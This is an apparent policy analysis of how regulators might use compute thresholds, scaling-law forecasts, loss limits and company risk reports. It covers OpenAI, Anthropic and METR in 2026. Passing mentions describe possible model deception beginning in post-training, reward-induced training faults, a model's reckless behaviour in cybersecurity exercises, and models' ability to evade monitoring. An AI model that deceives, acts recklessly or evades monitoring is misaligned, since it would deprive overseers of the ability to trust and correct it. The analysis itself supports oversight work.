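OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and abandoned GPT-6.1 before the month was over. GPT-6.1 may have been the same pretrained model with more post-training, which raises the question of whether officials should count training runs separately or together. Suppose pretraining took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the later work added 20%, the upper end of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan reported. The total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. If officials count each run separately, the later work is only 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations and needs no notice, although the deception could have begun there. But counting the runs together would require the company to give notice of every update, however small, once a pretrained model is above the threshold.

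A lower threshold, such as the European figure of 10²⁵, would cover more models, including any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The phrase "under 10²⁶" does not show how many such Claude models there are. A lower threshold would also not stay useful for long if better algorithms drive most progress. Belfield conceded that this condition would undermine the proposals, and Kaplan's post suggests that it largely holds.

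Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to select companies by their total spending. Even then, a regulator could hardly read a separate plan for every experiment the size of Google's. The company could instead file one standing rule for those experiments, such as a ban on grading the model's written reasoning, and let inspectors check a random sample of runs against it.

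## How well capabilities can be predicted before training

A developer can forecast a model's capabilities honestly and carefully and still be wrong, whereas it can choose to obey a standing rule, such as a ban on grading a model's written reasoning. Forecasts are of little use to a regulator unless they are right reasonably often, and how often they are right depends heavily on what developers are trying to predict.

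### Scaling laws

Developers are best at predicting pretraining loss. To measure it, engineers run the model on text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues showed that the loss of language models falls along a smooth curve as training grows. A common version of this scaling law is:

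L(C) = E + a / Cᵇ

C is the number of operations, and researchers fit the constants E, a and b to the results of small runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same factor each time C grows tenfold.

Suppose the developer in the invented filing makes three trial runs:

| Operations | Loss |
|---|---|
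| 10²² | 2.300 |
| 10²³ | 2.066 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.900 |

The loss falls by 0.234 and then by 0.166, which is 71% as much. If each further tenfold increase in compute brings 71% of the previous drop, the loss levels off at about 1.50, which is 0.40 below the loss of the largest trial. The planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations is 300 times larger than that trial, or about 2.48 tenfold steps. The gap should therefore shrink to 0.40 × 0.71²·⁴⁸, or 0.17, which gives a forecast loss of 1.67.

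Small errors in the trial runs become larger errors in the forecast. If the largest trial had come out at 1.91, the forecast from the same method would have been 1.71, so an error of 0.01 in the trial becomes 0.04 in the forecast. Developers can reduce this problem by making more than three trial runs.

The curve also assumes that the big run follows the same recipe as the small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help little in small runs but a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tried it only at the smaller size might reject it.

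Data also matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on them. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, thirty million times fewer than the invented run, so the exact ratio may not carry over. Even so, an official who knows only the number of operations can't work out how good the model will be. The formula's constants are specific to one recipe, and the developer has the trial runs that determine them. A filing that gave a predicted loss without those trial results would be very hard to check.

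### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known public test of such forecasts is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, without using any partial results from the run. The prediction came from a curve fitted to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The final loss closely matched the prediction.

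OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, as measured by HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It registered the predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began.

OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate, which is easier to extrapolate than the pass rate itself. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and one that solves it once in a hundred will both usually fail on a single try, but the difference between them is clear on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate,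 but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The omission of the hardest problems matters more for regulation than the successful predictions do. If small models never solve a problem, there is no pass rate to extrapolate. A developer filing a training plan would have the same difficulty predicting a dangerous ability that no existing model has.

In one task, called "hindsight neglect", a model reads about a bet and its outcome, then judges whether taking the bet was a good decision given the odds. Larger models had been doing worse on it, apparently because the outcome misled them. Anyone extending that trend would have forecast a further decline, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

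OpenAI chose which of its own forecasts to publish, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The forecasts also date from a time when post-training contributed much less to a model's capabilities.

### From loss to test scores

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied why a model's score on multiple-choice tests is harder to predict than its loss, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, because the model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each wrong one.

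For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 10% and the best wrong option 9%, while a larger model gives them 12% and 13%. The larger model has a lower loss but gets the answer wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step from the raw probability to the final score weakened the relation with computation, because the probabilities of the wrong options fluctuate as models grow. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting those probabilities too.

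Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) then asked how often a simple law works for individual tasks. In existing data on 46 tasks, they found a close fit for 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores were too noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse with scale. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as using a different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this result and an older finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks.

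Newer methods do better, at least on ordinary benchmarks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict other models' later scores from their earlier ones. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional S-shaped curve. But the network needs scores from a training run already under way, so it can help an inspector at a checkpoint much more than an official reading a plan.

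Average scores across tasks tend to be smoother than scores on single tasks, because some of the noise cancels out. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the published scores of about 100 models and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in scores. Within a family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of computation, though some families gained much more than others from the same amount of computation. They could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps, from its scores on simpler tests. They also registered their fitted curves in advance so that anyone could check them against future models. For a planned model with no scores yet, though, a forecaster would first have to assume how efficiently its family uses computation.

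In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Each method started from either a model's training computation or its release date, and predicted the score directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability. After trying the methods on past data from 38 models, they used release dates and Elo ratings, which are based on people's preferences between models' answers, to forecast scores on three tests of agents. They forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, and that agents built with little effort to draw out the model's abilities would score 54%.

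By then the best result was about 81%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was somewhat high. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts is a bigger concern for anyone writing a filing, because both forecasts are for the same test on the same date and differ only in elicitation.

Even a smooth trend in average performance can change. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on it began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Extending the trend of the previous two years would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

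### Forecasting reinforcement learning

A forecast of the finished model therefore has to include reinforcement learning, for which scaling laws are newer and cover shorter distances. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report the most encouraging experiment. They trained models on maths problems with checkable answers and measured the share of problems solved. Since this share can't exceed 100%, they used a curve that levels off:

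R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the share solved at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training, and the fitted curve closely predicted the result at 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

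This forecast required data from half of the run it was predicting. A hypothetical pair of runs shows why less data would not have been enough. Both start at 20% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain at 10,000 chip-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half its gain at 19,000. They are less than 0.2 percentage points apart after 1,000 chip-hours, and both solve 26.7% of the problems after 2,000. At 100,000, one solves 56% and the other 79%. A regulator couldn't have told from early results alone which of the two runs it was watching.

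Technical details that a filing would probably not mention can also move the ceiling. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, though the same change made little difference once they had combined it with their other improvements. The curve predicts success only on new problems of the kind used in training. In some runs that used fewer problems per training step, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while the score on problems like those in training kept rising, so a correct forecast of that score would have misled people about the benchmarks.

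*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolating to twice the computation was highly reliable for maths and for average scores. Results in coding and planning varied more, because training on them was noisier. Coding and planning are also closer to the abilities that worry regulators, and to the 200 software tasks in the invented filing.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extrapolated further in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, working with programs trained to play two video games rather than with language models. Raw game scores extrapolated poorly, so they compared the programs with one another and gave them Elo ratings, which rose steadily with the logarithm of computation. At a hundred times the computation used for the fit, the programs were about 80 points weaker than forecast in both games. This is a modest error for an extrapolation that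 long, since a player rated 80 points above an opponent wins about 61% of the time.

However, an Elo rating has no fixed meaning outside the group of players. A regulator could learn from it that a new model will usually beat the last one, but not what the new one can do. Zheng and colleagues also found that progress in one game concealed a change in the program's behavior. The program first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon for more reward and largely stopped fighting. During this change, a smaller model did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers all such environments.

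Other researchers have tried to predict the effect of post-training from the pretrained model:

- In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher rewards after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Loss was better at ranking the models than at giving the size of the difference: before reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between loss and reward was −0.92, but a fitted curve explained only 70% of the variation. The models were tiny by current standards, with as few as 32 million parameters.
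- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) measured how often a pretrained model solved a maths problem at least once in several attempts. Models that did better on this before reinforcement learning generally also did better after it.
- *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found only a weak correlation between pretrained models' scores on common knowledge tests and their later results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.
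- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models with up to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently one with 72 billion would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but with diminishing returns, and the 32-billion model was ahead at first for the same computation.

All of these need a pretrained model to measure. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) is the most useful of them for filings. Across two pretrained models and eighteen runs, runs on the same model tended to fix the same problems, which differed between the two models. Versions that had already been post-trained predicted these gains better than anything the researchers could measure in advance. A developer planning another round of post-training on a model it already has can therefore predict a good deal about the result. This might have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, if it was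 an update of that kind. The findings do not help with a plan for a completely new model.

### The dispute over limits on loss

In late November 2026 Pachocki suggested basing a limit on the most predictable of these quantities. Companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. (The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that the other techniques largely make use of it.

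According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI measures these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with those from the trial runs above.

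Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Abilities could be matched to losses only afterwards. A company might therefore know before a run that its model will reach a loss of 0.69 and still have little idea what the model will be able to do.

Kaplan replied twelve days after Pachocki's post. He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

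Kaplan illustrated the first drawback with OpenAI's models, setting their losses beside their scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 had a loss 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either model but scored 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

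These figures are hard to reconcile with a limit on loss alone. They don't refute Pachocki's broader claim that pretraining supplies the intelligence, since reinforcement learning may achieve more on a better pretrained model, as it did in the small-scale experiments. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the omission among four challenges that Pachocki himself raised in his post. The others are that companies' loss figures are hard to compare, that a loss does not correspond to any particular danger, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

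Larsen and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, analysed a simple rule under which companies stop training models with a lower loss for at least a few months. They give an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model could assign zero probability to the letter Z and still be very capable, but its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, so it would comply with any lower limit on loss. An auditor would notice that at once, but subtler tricks probably exist, and some cases would be unclear, such as a company switching from next-token prediction to a different training objective.

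A more ordinary problem is that companies can use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 on a text of 100 tokens, for a total of 90. If another tokenizer cuts the same text into 90 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.00, even though the model predicts the text equally well. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of different companies' curves but not their levels, but Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build one test set for everyone.

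They partly strengthen Kaplan's case about the danger of driving companies towards reinforcement learning. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. The training faults at Google and Anthropic add to the concern, because those faults arose from the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much extra reinforcement learning a limit would cause, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much as they can.

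Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. Companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and progress could jump when the limit ended or if someone broke it or stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They still support the proposal as it stands because it would provide more time, though they prefer other ways of slowing down.

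Kaplan's objections are convincing if loss is the only limit but much weaker if it is one of several, and Pachocki had proposed "other measurements" from the beginning. Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is. But a company can calculate before a run whether the run will cross a limit on loss, and nobody has published a comparable method for the ability to evade monitoring.

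### Why the loss fell faster than expected

Pachocki's data also raise doubts about forecasting the loss itself. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who found the sevenfold acceleration in data on 13 OpenAI models, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the older trend from February to November would have expected a fall of less than 0.02. The newer trend gives almost 0.12, and the difference between the two is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

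OpenAI's scaling laws may still have predicted each run accurately from the company's trials, because a scaling law applies to one recipe, while a trend over time combines many recipes and budgets. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar explanation. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then combined the research from that whole period. gw does not claim to be certain, but argues that METR should have included this as the default explanation.

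If that account is right, people inside OpenAI could have seen the change coming from the company's trial runs, while outsiders with only a graph could not. This is a fairly strong argument for filings. Part of the acceleration may not be real, however. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 and that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

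The acceleration complicates an argument Caputo made in January 2025, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that rules based on the size of pretraining runs were losing their justification. Laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assume that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI. Caputo pointed to growing evidence that scaling up pretraining was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to models that reason before they answer.

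OpenAI's figures for 2026 contradict the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Much of Caputo's conclusion still holds, because a rule about pretraining misses gains from post-training, and a rule based on operation counts misses gains from better methods.

### What developers can forecast

The evidence supports a rough ranking, from the easiest forecast to the hardest:

| Subject of the forecast | Best evidence so far | What the forecaster needs |
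|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's close prediction from runs 10,000 times smaller | Trial runs with the same recipe |
| Average benchmark scores | Smooth trends across many models, with a sharp bend in 2024 | Scores of related models and an estimate of post-training gains |
| Single tasks | A simple law fitted 39% of tasks | Small models that sometimes succeed, or early results from the run |
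| Dangerous abilities | A few forecasts for cybersecurity exercises | Easier tests that reliably give early warning |
| Behaviour | No established law | A model to test |

Dangerous abilities are harder to predict than ordinary tasks partly because many of them require a long series of successes. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and the model gets only one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 36%, and at 98% it is 67%. A forecaster who predicts 90% per step when the true rate is 95% would therefore estimate the attack to be a third as likely as it is. Forecasters would also have to account for retries, since real attackers can often repeat a failed step.

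Behaviour is the hardest to predict because it depends on what training happens to reward and on the model's situation, and neither has to change steadily with scale. No curve relating computation or loss to test scores would have predicted how recklessly Mythos 5 behaved in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

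## Published forecasts and what happened next

A public record listing developers' predictions beside the results would show how well they forecast. OpenAI proposed to start one in its 2023 report on GPT-4, writing that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

No developer seems to have built such a register since. The system cards published with new models mostly describe what the finished model can do, with little about what the company expected before training. Some contain estimates of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.5 times or more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But that figure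 isn't a forecast, because it describes the company's pace when it wrote the card.

The nearest substitutes for published forecasts are targets, thresholds and risk reports. To score one, an outsider has to know what quantity it refers to, how to measure that quantity, and what the deadline is.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

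Anyone can check the date, but Altman's announcement included no tasks or success rate, and the later definition has no success rate either. The word "can" therefore applies to an agent that finishes a three-day task once in five attempts as well as to one that finishes it nine times in ten.

In November, OpenAI published success rates for its agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October, working without help, they completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They probably did worse on tasks lasting days, because more can go wrong in a longer task. A sceptic could conclude that OpenAI had missed its target. The company could answer that interns get help, and that agents succeed more often under human direction than alone. OpenAI's wording is compatible with both positions, so the November figures don't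 settle whether it met the target.

OpenAI also had more control over this outcome than a forecaster usually does, since it was building the system and could choose when to declare success. Its September post includes other evidence: researchers were writing more code, running more experiments and giving agents harder work. But OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with those measures.

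### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic did choose a number. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if two things hold:

1. It observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
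2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was a factor of just below two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

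The public version described 1.97 as less than two, which is accurate but would have led readers to imagine a larger gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

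In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A threshold that a company can meet by expecting something can trigger precautions while there is still time to prepare, as a declared plan is supposed to do. It also protects the company from being accused of noticing too late. But the declaration is hard to check. If the next models bring slower progress than expected, Anthropic could fairly say that it had acted out of caution. Outsiders could judge how accurate the expectation was only if Anthropic also published which models it had in mind, how fast it expected progress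 to be, and how likely it thought this was.

The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also list an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Revising a poor threshold is sensible, but outsiders comparing one report with the next then have to work out which version each used.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was much less certain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. Its team was not unanimous.

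The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

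An official would have trouble applying Anthropic's threshold to these numbers for two reasons. First, the baselines differ. Anthropic compares its pace with the *fastest* sustained period before AI helped much, while METR used the average pace over about a year and a half, which may have been unusually slow. Second, AI may not have caused all of the current acceleration. METR guesses that it accounts for perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.72 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether that is enough depends on whether AI must supply the whole doubling or just most of it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Because the rule says "plausibly", that is a fair reading, though others are possible.

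Outsiders who had followed only released models would have had a weaker case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

"Twice as fast" can also refer to several quantities, and a forecast that doesn't specify one is easy to reinterpret later. Capabilities grow through more computing and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and computing grows as before, progress in methods has to triple for total growth to double. If methods used to supply two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

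Cotra arrives at the same range, 2.5 to 3, and then estimates how much more labour that would take. If results depend equally on labour and on computing for experiments, tripling the results with the same computing takes nine times the labour (3²). New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess for today is about ten times the labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. A company could therefore describe the same situation as a speed-up of two, three or ten times.

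### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement.

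METR had access to Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to its report, which Mowshowitz quotes, but it could not publish details of them. At least one company therefore had the predictions that Belfield thought companies should have and was willing to show them to an outsider. These forecasts are the closest known equivalent to the capability forecast in a declared plan.

Anthropic's cooperation had limits. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing between capabilities and safety. Lifland and colleagues' proposal for minimum computing shares would depend on knowing that split.

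Earlier reviews were narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak because of its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. By October, METR believed that such an acceleration was probably under way. This hardly counts as a successful forecast, though, because Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

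Some of Anthropic's other claims about the future are too loosely worded to score. In its first report on sabotage, in 2025, it argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low" but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended this assessment to future models within a stated scope. This makes the assessment a kind of forecast, and readers can at least see from the scope when it stops applying. But the claim concerns actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, so even a serious incident might not contradict it. The headings of the August 2026 report rate various dangers as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". These ratings are useful to someone deciding whether to worry, but scoring them would also require a probability for each phrase and an observation that could show it was wrong.

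### How outsiders have done

Independent forecasters usually put numbers and dates on their predictions. The largest test of such predictions that has begun to produce results is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which included specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

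The institute reported in 2025 that superforecasters had, on average, put the chance of a gold medal by that year at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the actual results a 7% to 20% chance, and specialists 21% to 44%.

Other outsiders' forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. GPT-5 scored about 75% in August. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast somewhat too high a score on the same software tasks.

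| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI gold medal in mathematics | 2035 | 2025 | Ten years too late |
| Specialists, 2022 | The same | 2030 | 2025 | Five years too late |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | About 75% | 10 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | About 81% | 6 points too high |
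| Ryan Greenblatt | Speed-up of AI research in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic | Too low |

The last forecast, reported by Mowshowitz, came from Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. The forecast was probably too low, although it may not refer to quite the same quantity as METR's result, and METR attributes only part of that result to AI.

These five forecasts are too few to establish a general bias, and they are among the better-known ones. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, where models were already improving steadily, missed by 10 points or less. The largest errors were about changes with little trend to follow. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on the software test, but Mowshowitz puts METR's estimate of the acceleration several months ahead of the paper's timeline. A company that forecasts ordinary benchmarks well may therefore still be surprised by the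 development its regulator most wants to hear about.

### The wording of safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks contain a different kind of statement about the future. They set out what the company will do if a model reaches a given ability, usually without estimating when that will be. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve published frameworks, counts how many contain each part:

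| Part of the framework | Companies, out of twelve |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to elicit a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |
| How often or when to test | 9 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

A framework can contain all of these and still be hard to apply. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This defines the user and the baseline but not how much assistance is meaningful, so two honest assessors could study the same trial and disagree. Microsoft's levels for biological and similar weapons depend on whether a model offers "some assistance" or "meaningful uplift". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science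 is still developing.

That defence has some merit. xAI and the start-up Magic rely much more heavily on benchmark scores, which anyone can check against a set threshold, but a model's score doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice takes a middle course by requiring companies to define "measurable" risk tiers.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall comes from things no company does.

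Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether sixteen companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. They could count only what companies had made public, so a zero may mean either that a company's security is poor or that the company hasn't disclosed it.

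### The first documents under California's law

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the state can enforce a company's own commitments. A company that publishes precise thresholds therefore exposes itself to more liability than one that publishes vague ones.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues of how to carry out SB 53. They describe the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still count the level of detail in a framework among the design choices California faces. They also want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

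If California has not settled how detailed a framework must be, nobody can judge the first year's documents against an official standard, and a company that wrote in general terms may have complied fully. Singer and colleagues argue that early decisions will shape how the state manages risks for years. California could easily add a rule on detail now, for instance by asking companies to state the test and score at which each threshold applies and to explain any threshold that has no test.

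Several contributors now work for organizations with a stake in the outcome. One writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. Their experience is useful to those employers, but their moves also show how few people outside the companies and the government can check these documents.

### How many statements can anyone score?

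Very few of the developers' statements meet all three conditions, a quantity, a way to measure it and a date:

| Statement | Quantity and measure | Date | Can the public score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 | Loss and pass rate on named tests | End of the run | Yes, for the results OpenAI published |
| OpenAI's research intern | No success rate | September 2026 | Only the date |
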